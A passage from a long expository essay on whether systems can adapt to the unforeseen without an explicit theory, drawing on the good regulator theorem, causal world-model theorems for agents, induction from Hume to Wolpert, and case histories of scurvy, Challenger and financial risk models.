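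Sharing experience across a fleet of cars would speed up learning, but if all the cars learned the same lesson, they would remain copies of one another. A wrong lesson would spread as fast as a right one. Silver and Sutton's proposal addresses the criticism that machines stop learning once they are in use, but it does not by itself provide the variety that Lehman and colleagues consider just as important.

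### How much of the premise survives

The record suggests that trained systems often do badly when they first meet something new, and much better once their developers have had time to respond. Wayve's system needed eight weeks of American data, and the leading score on ARC-AGI-3 took about six months to rise from almost nothing to 62.7 percent. Astra's results are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that training on anticipated cases leaves a machine helpless with new ones.

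In the terms used earlier for living things, the lineage has so far been more robust than the individual. But these machines improve in a way quite unlike natural selection. Waymo's engineers had an explicit account of how their system worked, and they used it to trace the delays to a backlog of requests, work out what would reduce it, and repair a failure that their training and testing had not prevented.

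## Whether a theory is hidden in what adapts

Lehman and colleagues are right that mussels and immune cells cope without an explicit theory, if "explicit" means that someone has stated it. Unlike Waymo's engineers, who could explain how their cars worked, mussels and immune cells can't state a theory. But they may still contain an implicit model, which is unstated information about the surroundings carried by a system's structure or behaviour. Some theorists argue that anything able to cope with enough change must contain one.

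In Lo and Zhao's model, for example, a lineage grows fastest when the share of its members that take action A matches the chance that A succeeds. If nine-tenths of a long-established lineage take A, a biologist can infer that A has succeeded about nine times in ten, even though no member of the lineage knows this figure.

### The good regulator theorem

Ashby, who built the homeostat, and the engineer Roger Conant later tried to prove that, in general, a good regulator must model the system it controls (Conant and Ashby, 1970, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*). Engineers had treated making a model as one of several ways to control a system. Conant and Ashby thought a model could develop as the regulator improved, without anyone building it on purpose, and they expected this to hold for the brain.

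Their proof involves a system in some state S, a regulator that makes a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. In a heated room, S is the weather, R is the heater setting and Z is the temperature. Conant and Ashby measure success by how little the outcome varies, using its entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the probabilities spread out.

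Suppose three kinds of weather are equally likely. In two of them the heater always makes the room comfortable. In the third it switches with equal probability between a setting that makes the room comfortable and one that makes it too warm. The room is then comfortable five times in six, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the heater always used the comfortable setting, the entropy would fall to zero. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy, so the best regulator never randomizes between different outcomes in the same state. It might still randomize between settings with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to a given state in the same way, which means that R is a function of S.

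Conant and Ashby count any such function as a model, and critics object that the function can be constant. If one setting suits every kind of weather, a heater stuck at that setting qualifies as a model of the weather, as *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out. The same article repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F. The temperature has very low entropy, but the room is too hot to live in. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial.

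John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that merely copies what it observes would count as a model. He repairs the theorem by asking what a regulator has to remember. In his version, the regulator receives some evidence about the system and stores a summary. Later it learns which decision it faces and has to choose well using only the summary and this new information.

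Suppose the chance of rain is either 60 or 70 percent, depending on the evidence. If the only later decision is whether to take a free umbrella, the summary needn't record which. But it must if someone might offer a bet worth taking only when the chance is above 65 percent. Wentworth proves that if the possible decisions are varied enough, and the regulator has to decide optimally while storing as little as it can, the summary must contain exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports. Such a summary is much closer to what people mean by a model.

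His conditions are demanding, though. A system with plenty of memory could store the raw evidence instead, and one that only needs to perform well enough could store less. His conditions also fix the range of possible decisions in advance.

Ashby's homeostat, which reacts only once a magnet has passed its limit, shows how much a machine can do with very little information about its surroundings. Conant and Ashby call this kind of control primitive, because the regulator can respond only after an error has occurred. A cow can do better, because when icy air hits it, its skin detects the cold and its body produces extra heat before its blood has cooled. That response relies on the fact that cold air tends to be followed by cold blood, a regularity the homeostat does not use.

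### Reading a model from choices

Richens and Everitt (2024) give the strongest version of the rival thesis in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

A causal model represents what causes what, as well as what usually goes together. Storms often follow a low barometer reading, so the reading is useful for predicting them, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. A causal model has arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each effect given its direct causes, so it can be used to predict what will happen when someone interferes.

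In Richens and Everitt's set-up, the environment consists of a fixed list of variables, each with a finite number of values. The agent observes some of them and makes one decision, which doesn't alter any variable that affects its score. A shift changes one or more variables without reference to the others, for example by holding a variable at one value or adding noise to it. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one change happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent learns which shift has occurred but can't practise under it.

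Richens and Everitt require the agent's regret, its loss compared with the best policy, to be at most δ under every shift σ:

E[U under the agent's policy] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ,

where U is the score and E its expected value. If δ is zero, the agent's choices determine every arrow and every probability among the variables that bear on its score. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, and the weakest causal links may be lost. The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions that depend on exact numerical coincidences. It also requires that no single decision is best whatever the environment is like, since an agent could make that decision without knowing anything.

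The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a fisherman decides each evening whether to sail the next day. Sailing is worth 2 in calm weather and −8 in a storm, and staying at home is worth 0. An experimenter with unlimited powers tells him that with probability q she will force the barometer to read low and leave the weather alone. Otherwise she will create a storm. When q is small he stays at home, and when it is close to 1 he sails. If s is the chance of a storm after she forces the barometer low, the two choices are equally good when

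q(2 − 10s) − 8(1 − q) = 0, which gives s = 1 − 0.8/q.

If a fisherman who always makes the best choice switches at q = 0.89, then s is about 0.1. The experimenter repeats the test with the barometer forced high. If he switches at the same point, the chance of a storm is still about 0.1, so the barometer's reading has no effect on the weather. She has learned this from his choices alone, and with more tests of this kind she could recover the whole causal model.

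Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any shift in the same variables. Having a causal model and being able to adapt therefore require the same information.

This equivalence concerns what an observer can recover, not how the agent thinks. An astronomer could learn a lot about the Moon's orbit from accurate tide tables, although a table can't reason. The fisherman might reason about air pressure or follow a habit that always gives the right answer, but the theorem shows that the habit must carry the same information as the reasoning.

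### Longer tasks and hidden changes

The 2024 theorem leaves out most of what a robot does, because its agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that acts repeatedly and has to achieve many different goals in one environment. A goal can consist of up to n steps in a given order, and the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. An observer can then estimate the probability P of each possible result of each action, with an error of at most

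√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method again relies on choices. Suppose a robot's gripper sometimes drops cups. An observer offers the robot two ways to succeed, lifting a cup more than 30 times in 50 attempts or lifting it 30 times or fewer. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. If it prefers "more than 30" but rejects "more than 35", its gripper probably works between 60 and 70 percent of the time.

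When n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error for an event that happens half the time is at most about 0.11. For an event with a probability of 1 percent, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. The theorem guarantees least about rare events, which are especially important when one failure can kill.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. Real agents are better at some tasks than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) ties the accuracy of each part of the model to the agent's performance on goals that depend on that part. An agent may therefore model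 one part of its world well and another poorly.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can do its task perfectly even when an observer can learn nothing from its choices about the probabilities in its environment. Simple organisms and machines could therefore respond well from moment to moment without a predictive model.

In the 2024 theorem, someone tells the agent what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It proves that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each when it reaches that point. The agent doesn't have to remember differences that never affect what it should do.

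The test, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach either the upper or the lower arm, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent that picked one direction and kept to it would succeed half the time. The agent without memory succeeded in only 19 percent of episodes, because training pulled it in both directions and it often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 percent.

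When these agents first reached the fork, Yamin and colleagues could not tell from the agents' memories whether the controls were swapped, because nothing in the corridor could have revealed it. Once the agents had tried one arm and come back, the researchers could tell at least 97 percent of the time. The agents had learned which of the two worlds they were in from a single harmless mistake, so their trial and error also produced a model, though a very small one.

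### Whether the theorems reach the unforeseen

All these results assume a set of possibilities fixed in advance. Richens and Everitt's agent faces every shift in a fixed set of variables, and they say that their analysis doesn't cover adding a new one. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, that the environment's probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is final. ForkWorld has two versions, and the agents trained on both.

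Richens and Everitt answer part of this well. Coping with an unannounced shift is harder than coping with a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. And a shift in a familiar variable can have an unfamiliar cause. If a spider jams the barometer, a fisherman who understands barometers can ignore the reading once he notices that it is stuck, even if he never imagined the spider. Many surprises probably change familiar quantities in unexpected ways like this.

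But suppose a cargo ship loses its containers overnight and they drift just below the surface. The fisherman has a perfect model of barometers and storms, so he sails on a calm morning and hits a container. No test of his choices about the weather would have revealed this weakness. The theorems don't imply that he must fail. He might survive because his boat has a thick hull, which he chose for some other reason.

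The theorems also require small regret under every shift, which means that one policy must do nearly as well as possible each time. Evolution often works without this. A mussel population, for example, survives the loss of nearly all its larvae. Diversify-and-filter can therefore succeed in a new situation through a variant that had no information about it. The lineage gains some information about the new conditions afterwards, when selection spreads that variant.

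So the theorems rule out one reading of "without explicit theory", that a single agent could adapt well to a wide range of changes without learning anything about how its world works, but they don't refute Lehman and colleagues. For situations outside the list, they don't show that an agent needs a model or that having one will help.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended nearly the opposite view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Robots of the time typically built an internal description of a room, planned a route through it and then moved. Brooks thought this was the wrong way to begin, and proposed building robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to movements. The robots would respond to what they sensed instead of consulting a description of the world.

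One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that found a can drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can, but it sent no signal to the arm that a can was there. The arm started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped. Because the robot had no fixed predictions about what came next, it could respond if someone moved an object or got in its way. A robot with a detailed plan might have kept following the plan despite the change.

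Brooks's approach works well when the robot can sense the relevant facts. A robot that uses the world as its model can look to see where a chair is, but it can find out what would happen if it pushed the chair down the stairs only by pushing it. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as ruling out the approach that Brooks hoped would work, but the theorem applies to agents that pursue many long sequences of goals, and Herbert had one job that it could do mostly by reacting. Herbert's rules also contained some information about its surroundings. Reaching out when its wheels stopped made sense only if a can was usually within reach at that point, and the engineers had arranged for this.

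### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People can state theories, but they don't always need them to improve a tool. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track and had a sliding weight on each of its four spokes. Moving the weights towards the centre makes the wheel easier to spin up. Placing them unevenly can also help, because the heavy side pushes the wheel at the start as it falls.

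The volunteers worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster and could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Derex and colleagues tested the volunteers' understanding by showing them pairs of wheels and asking which would be faster. The wheels became faster along the chains, but the later volunteers understood them no better than the earlier ones.

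In another version, each volunteer could also pass on a written theory. This had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most of the theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited such a theory explored a narrower range of wheels and tended to overlook the other factor. A stated theory can therefore hinder people if it is incomplete and they trust it.

In a partial replication published in 2021, François Osiurak and colleagues found that understanding did increase as the wheels improved. They argue that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects act on one another, is important to the development of technology. Their result makes it doubtful that people generally improve tools without learning how they work. But it doesn't show that understanding caused the improvement, because someone who inherits a fast wheel also has a better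 example to learn from.

Even the original experiment doesn't show that people can do without causal knowledge. The volunteers were adults who had seen things roll, and they didn't choose their arrangements at random. The conditions were also ideal for trial and error, since every attempt produced a clear score and a slow wheel did no harm.

Traditional crafts are a more realistic test because the people who practise them depend on the results. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied bow-makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, and reported in 2021 that the bow-makers understood some of the mechanics of their bows but not all. A bow-maker can reason about the parts he understands and copy the rest from bows that have worked. Copying preserves what earlier makers discovered, but it helps him little if the usual wood runs out and the substitute bends differently.

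### Having a model, stating it and inspecting it

The phrase "without explicit theory" conflates three abilities that don't always occur together. A system can have a model without being able to state it, as the lineage in Lo and Zhao's example does. People can state a theory that leaves out much of what their product embodies. The last wheel in a chain may have well-placed weights for both reasons, while its maker's theory mentions only one. The advantage of a stated theory is that people can derive consequences from it for cases they have never met.

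The 2025 method needs only an agent's choices, so outsiders could in principle use it to inspect the model in a machine whose owner keeps its inner workings secret. That would matter to a regulator deciding whether to approve the machine. However, the method may miss knowledge that the agent has but uses badly, and it depends on the experimenter knowing what to ask about. She could recover the fisherman's model because she already knew what sailing was worth to him and had thought of barometers and storms, but she would not have known to ask about drifting containers if she had never thought of them.

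## What past success can and cannot show

Before he hit a drifting container, the fisherman had gone out on hundreds of calm mornings and come home every time. Most people would take that as a good reason to expect another safe trip. Natural selection and the homeostat depend on something similar, because both keep whatever has worked so far. Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about whether anything justifies relying on past success in this way.

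### The bread and the chicken

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume used the example of bread, which had always nourished him. He could perceive its colour, weight and texture, but not whatever makes it nourishing. He asked why he should expect the next loaf to nourish him when all he knew was that it looked the same.

Logic alone can't show that the future will resemble the past, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change. Something that looks exactly like snow could taste of salt or burn like fire. Experience can't show it either, because arguing that nature will stay regular since it has been regular so far assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which is the very thing in doubt. Hume still wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. He denied only that people's trust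 in it comes from reasoning.

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known illustration in 1912, in the chapter "On Induction" of *The Problems of Philosophy*. In it, a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck.

An old formula, due to the French mathematician Laplace, puts the chance that an unbroken run of n successes will continue at

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

By this formula, the chicken's chance of a meal is 92 percent after ten days and 99 percent after a hundred, so it is highest on the morning the man kills it. The formula assumes that every day is a separate trial with the same unknown chance of food. But the man feeds the chicken in order to eat it, and each meal brings it closer to the weight at which he will kill it.

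Russell thought that all such expectations rest on a principle of induction: the more often two things have occurred together without exception, the more probable it is that they will do so again. Experience can't prove this principle without the circular reasoning Hume identified, and a surprise can't disprove it, because the principle only makes repetition probable. Russell concluded that people must accept it on its own merits or give up any justification for their expectations. *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* argues that his justification fails, and philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement.

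Russell also made the more practical point that how strongly a run of successes supports a prediction depends on what else someone knows about the subject. A man who has seen a thousand white swans may reasonably expect the next to be white, but he should be less confident if he learns that colour varies a great deal within many animal species.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert expressed Hume's worry mathematically. His no-free-lunch theorem concerns learning algorithms, which are any rules that turn observations into predictions about new cases.

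Suppose a forager sorts berries by whether they are red and whether they are shiny, which gives four kinds. Each kind is either safe or poisonous, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds. She has learned whether three of the kinds are safe, so only two worlds fit what she knows.

| Red, shiny | What she has found | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| 0, 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
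| 1, 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1, 1 | Nothing yet | Safe | Poisonous |

In world A, a berry is safe if it has at least one of the two features. In world B, it is safe if it has exactly one. Her observations fit both worlds perfectly, but whatever she predicts about the fourth kind is right in one and wrong in the other.

According to the general theorem, if every possible world is equally likely, all algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside their training data. With two possible answers, and each mistake counting the same, that error is one-half. The proof uses the same argument as the fourth berry example. For any case the learner hasn't seen, half the worlds that fit the data have one answer and half have the other.

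More data doesn't help predict untried cases. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 kinds of berry, and a forager who had tried a million of them would still have only an even chance of being right about each of the other 48,576.

A scientist choosing between learning methods usually hides part of her data, trains each method on the rest and keeps the one that best predicts the hidden part. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a colleague who keeps the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the colleague does just as well. Wolpert can hardly imagine a scientist who would prefer the colleague's method. He argues that the usual choice depends on an assumption about what the world is like, and that nobody has yet expressed this assumption mathematically.

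*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all worlds are equally likely absurd for any real situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since no amount of observation would help predict unseen cases. They accept only a weaker result, which doesn't need this assumption. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

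Wolpert doesn't claim that the world is like this either. He uses the equal weighting as a tool, and his more basic result is that performance depends on how well an algorithm suits the problems it meets. In symbols, expected performance is

Σ P(f) × S(f),

where P(f) is the probability of world f and S(f) is the algorithm's score in that world. If worlds like A are nine times as common as worlds like B, a forager who predicts "safe" will be right nine times in ten. But the three berries she knows about can't tell her that ratio. She has to get it from somewhere else, such as botany, her grandmother, or instincts that evolution shaped in a great many earlier foragers.

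The theorem also depends on how heavily each mistake is weighted. Suppose eating a poisonous berry counts as a loss of 100 and missing a good one as a loss of 1. If worlds A and B are equally likely, eating the fourth kind has an average loss of 50, and leaving it alone has an average loss of 0.5. Leaving it alone is therefore the better choice, as it was with the unfamiliar mushroom, even though the forager knows nothing more about the berry.

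Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorem threatens ordinary machine learning less than it seems to. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, by which they mean the set of rules the user is willing to consider. Learning theory can guarantee that, with enough data of the same kind, the method will do nearly as well as the best rule in that set. It can't guarantee that the set contains a good rule, and a situation nobody conceived of may need one outside it.

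### What has to stay the same

Past success carries over to a new case only if something that produced it is still present. The learner doesn't have to know what that is. The zebra mussel benefited from the calcium in Lake Erie without knowing about it. But a learner that doesn't know what its success depends on can't tell when that condition is about to disappear.

A successful system may also have learned the wrong thing. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a program that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its training images of infected patients came from one collection, and those of uninfected patients from another. The program did extremely well on test images, partly because it had learned to tell the collections apart by details such as the space above a patient's shoulders. These details worked as long as the images came from the same two places, but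 they would be useless in a hospital that positions all its patients alike. The test scores could not reveal this, because the disease and the irrelevant details went together in the test images too.

### Lemons, limes and scurvy

Scurvy, which is fatal if untreated, is caused by a lack of vitamin C. The British navy had nearly eliminated the disease more than a century before chemists isolated the vitamin in 1932.

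In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, and oranges and lemons worked best. The James Lind Library quotes his wish to keep "the illusions of theory" from distorting his judgement. But according to *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002), he had a theory that faulty digestion caused the disease, and he didn't think of it as a dietary deficiency.

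The navy ordered lemon juice for all its ships on foreign service in 1799. Its hospital at Haslar had admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, but from 1806 to 1810 it admitted two. These figures appear in Maciej Cegłowski's history of scurvy on Idle Words (2010), which also describes how the navy later lost the cure.

Many people believed that lemon juice cured scurvy because it was acidic. In 1800, Trotter announced in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that he had cured the disease with citric acid crystals, which were cheaper than juice and kept in any climate. He judged them as good as the freshest fruit. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so something else must have cured his patients, perhaps fresh food.

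In 1860 the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, mainly because it preferred to buy from British colonies. People used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for both fruits, and limes are more acidic, so by the acid theory they should have worked even better. But fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as potent as lemon juice, according to the animal experiments in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918). The juice that sailors drank was weaker still, because suppliers left it in open tanks and pumped it through copper pipes, and both air and copper destroy the vitamin. When researchers tested navy and merchant samples on animals in 1918, many had no effect.

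For fifteen years hardly anyone noticed. Steamships had shortened most voyages, and a healthy person can go up to six months without vitamin C before scurvy appears. Crews usually reached fresh food in time, so they stayed well and people credited the juice. As with the forager's three berries, their good health was equally consistent with the juice working and with it doing nothing.

In 1875 George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole. Two members of his sledging party had scurvy within days of leaving the ship, and half the party were ill within five weeks. Some of the men who stayed on board also fell ill, although they had taken their juice every day.

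On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in 1894, the men who ate fresh polar bear stayed healthy. The ship's crew refused the bear and ate preserved meat. They fell ill and two died, although the doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, had watched each man swallow his lime juice. This was good evidence that the juice had failed, but it didn't show why. Koettlitz concluded that tainted meat caused scurvy and that the supposed benefit of citrus was a delusion. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, an 1859 review, describes an earlier polar crew that stayed free of the disease for two years and nine months. The ship's surgeon credited dry decks, daily sea-bathing and cheerfulness, and a band was thought to help keep the men cheerful.

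Robert Falcon Scott took Koettlitz on his first Antarctic expedition, where the medical staff inspected every tin of meat for signs of decay. Scurvy broke out anyway, and fresh seal meat and home-grown watercress cured it. Scott still suspected the tins, so he took seal meat on his next sledge journey. To save weight, he had it boiled repeatedly, which destroyed its vitamin C. All three men on the journey developed scurvy.

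Lind's trial shows that people can find a remedy by trial and error for a disease they misunderstand. They ran into difficulties when they changed the food, because they did not know which feature of it they had to preserve. Swapping the fruit, pumping the juice through copper and boiling the meat all looked harmless to them.

### Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. On 28 January 1986, one of these seals on Challenger leaked hot gas. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

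The seals had never behaved as their makers expected. A report published by the American Institute of Physics describes laboratory tests in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight, in which pressure opened a gap in the joint. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had assumed that pressure would close it. Two NASA engineers urged a redesign, but the agency rejected their advice. The shuttle then flew repeatedly, and on several flights hot gas eroded the seals or blew past them without causing a disaster.

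The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, examines how officials had interpreted those flights. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep. Officials therefore spoke of "a safety factor of three".

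Feynman thought this reversed the meaning of "safety factor". An engineer might design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for heavier lorries or flaws in the steel. If an ordinary lorry crosses the bridge and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Similarly, the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Feynman compared the reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the second.

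NASA also had a formula for the damage, which assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring, so doubling the heat would increase erosion by about half. Engineers had chosen 0.58 because it fitted some data from a similar material. The fit was loose, with some measurements twice what the formula gave and others half, so a ring with a predicted erosion of one-third of its radius might easily lose two-thirds. Nobody could predict how strong the jet of gas would be, and gas could leak past a ring that had hardly eroded.

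Cold was a further danger, because a ring has to spring outwards quickly as the gap opens, and cold rubber responds slowly. Tests by Thiokol's engineers showed that the rings lost some of their resilience even at 75°F (24°C) and nearly all of it at lower temperatures. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), had produced severe erosion, and Challenger took off at about 36°F (2°C).

The evening before, Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching at any temperature below 53°F, but managers overruled them. The engineers' charts of earlier damage showed no clear link with temperature, because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. The commission later included the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold launches being among the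 seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

So the record contained a warning for anyone who looked at the successes as well as the failures, but it included no launch near 36°F. The reason to expect trouble at that temperature came from understanding rubber and how the joint opened. Feynman demonstrated the effect of cold on the rubber on television by squeezing a piece of O-ring in a clamp and dipping it in iced water.

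A record of success also depends on what people count as a failure. Feynman found that the shuttle's main engines had turbine blades that cracked, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Under American aviation practice, any crack counts as a failure, and an engine may run for only half as long as two test engines have lasted. NASA set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds, the point at which it had already found a crack. Some people then argued that only a complete fracture should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Using that definition might have been safe if the cracks always grew slowly, but the evidence for this was three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades.

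### Tuned to the usual

The O-ring joint was a bad design, but a good design can also be fragile, sometimes because it suits ordinary conditions so well. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle called this "highly optimized tolerance". They illustrated it with a forest where sparks fall more often in some places than others, and a forester arranges firebreaks to lose as little timber as possible.

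In a simplified version, a forest has two halves of 1,000 acres each, and fires start 100 times as often in one as in the other. The forester can afford enough firebreaks to divide the forest into 22 plots, and each fire burns the whole of the plot where it starts. If pᵢ is the share of fires that start in half i, and nᵢ is its number of plots, the average loss per fire is

Σ pᵢ × 1,000 / nᵢ.

This is lowest when the number of plots in each half is proportional to the square root of its share of the fires. The best layout therefore has 20 plots in the busy half and 2 in the quiet one.

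| Plots in busy half / quiet half | Average loss with the usual pattern of fires | Average loss if fires start equally in both halves | Largest loss from one fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 / 11 | 91 acres | 91 acres | 91 acres |
| 20 / 2 | 54 acres | 275 acres | 500 acres |
| 16 / 6 | 64 acres | 115 acres | 167 acres |

As long as the pattern of sparks lasts, the optimized layout looks best, and a forester with years of records would have good evidence for it. But if a new railway starts sending sparks into the quiet half, that layout may lose three times as much as the even one. In Frank's paradox of robustness, protection lets the parts decay over time. The forest can become vulnerable without such decay, because the forester deliberately weakened the quiet half to put more firebreaks where they were more useful.

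The third layout is a compromise that gives up about 9 acres per fire in normal times but cuts the worst loss by two-thirds. A forester who worries about rare fires can therefore get a good deal of protection while giving up little, but only against dangers he has thought of. If a gale carries burning embers over the firebreaks, the whole forest may burn under any of the three layouts.

Carlson and Doyle think that organisms and advanced machines share this mixture of robustness and fragility. Natural selection adapts organisms to the dangers they often meet, as the desert plants' germination rates show. Organisms will differ in how closely they are adapted to those dangers and in how much resistance to other dangers they lose as a result.

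### How far explanations reach

Popper thought science could escape Hume's problem because it never needed induction. Nielson and Elton (2021) defend his account in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*. Scientists begin with a problem, such as the small discrepancy between Mercury's orbit and the predictions of Newton's physics. They guess at solutions and try to refute them. If one theory survives the tests and its rivals don't, it is rational to adopt the survivor, even though nobody has shown that it is true or even probable.

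The physicist David Deutsch builds on Popper's view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that good explanations have "reach", meaning that they solve problems beyond those that prompted them. For example, people in Europe wanted to know why they had winters. The explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans away from the sun for part of the year. From this, someone could work out without leaving Europe that Australia has its summer during the European winter. A European who knew only that every January had been cold might expect a cold January in Sydney too.

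Deutsch reinterprets Russell's chicken in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He argues that the same meals support opposite predictions under different explanations, so the chicken's mistake was not simply to extend a pattern. More food is a good sign if the man feeding the chicken is kind, but a bad one if he is fattening it for dinner.

Nielson and Elton argue that statistical models, unlike explanations, have no reach outside the area the data came from. A careful random sample of swans in sixteenth-century Europe would have contained only white ones. Black swans lived in Australia, but nobody could have learned from the statistics that location mattered.

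The history of scurvy supports Deutsch's claim. Once people understood that the body needs a fragile substance found in fresh food, they could explain the bear meat, the limes, the copper pipes and Scott's boiled seal together. They could also predict whether a new way of preserving juice would destroy the substance, and so identify the danger before any sailors died.

But testing alone does not single out such an explanation. World A and world B both fit everything the forager has observed, and Popper's method gives her no reason to act on one rather than the other when she finds the fourth berry. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon raised a similar objection. A theory has only passed tests in the past, so anyone who relies on it for the next bridge or flight is assuming that past success is a guide to the future.

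Deutsch has a partial answer. He prefers explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that changing any detail would spoil the explanation. The Greeks explained winter by the annual grief of a goddess, and they could have put another god or another motive in the story without changing its predictions. The explanation based on the Earth's tilt is harder to change, because the tilt also has to fit the height of the sun and the length of the day. This is a good reason to prefer it, but the preference still assumes that the world will go on fitting explanations of this kind. Theories are guesses that people test against experience, so they don't escape Hume's problem, even if they make much better use of that experience.

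### The harm a wrong theory can do

A wrong theory can also have reach. The idea that acid cured scurvy applied to lemons, limes and citric acid crystals alike, and it made people confident about fruit that nobody had properly tested. A navy that had no theory and kept buying the same lemons from the same growers would have protected its sailors better. Koettlitz's theory of tainted meat had even more reach, and it led Scott to believe that careful inspection would keep his men safe.

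Kay and King make this complaint about finance. In August 2007, as the financial crisis began, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs reported market moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. A standard deviation measures how much prices usually move in a day. Under the bell-shaped curve that many risk models used, a fall of 5 standard deviations should happen about once in 14,000 years of trading, and a fall of 25 would not be expected even once in the age of the universe. Kay and King conclude that these probabilities were true only of the imaginary market the banks' models described, not that the banks had been incredibly unlucky.

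Kay and King object to false precision more generally, because an exact figure hides the possibility that the model behind it is wrong. Suppose a model puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. If the model has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster in that case is one in a hundred, the overall chance is about one in 10,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Kay and King would probably distrust the 1 percent too, since nobody has a sound way to estimate it.

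NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at that rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers put the chance at about one in 100, close to what Feynman thought careful work could achieve with such rockets.

Kay and King think a simple model can help people understand a situation, as long as they don't mistake it for a description of the whole world. They advise decision-makers to begin by asking what is going on, and to prefer plans that hold up under several different accounts of the future.

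The worst damage comes from what people do because they trust the figure. A bank that owns £30 of assets for every £1 of its own money will lose all of its own money if those assets fall by 3.4 percent. Its managers may accept that risk if a model implies that such a fall is practically impossible. Managers who admitted that they did not know the odds would have a reason to keep more money in reserve, like the pilot who carries more fuel than the route requires.

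## When a mistake cannot be repeated

Banks can learn from another bank's failure, as long as some of them survive. Suppose a hundred castaways find a hundred kinds of mushroom on an island, three of them deadly, and each person eats a different kind. The next day three people are dead, and the other 97 know which kinds are safe. A lone castaway can't learn this way. She has a 97 percent chance of living if she eats the first kind she finds and then keeps to it, but she is certain to die if she tries them all to find the best.

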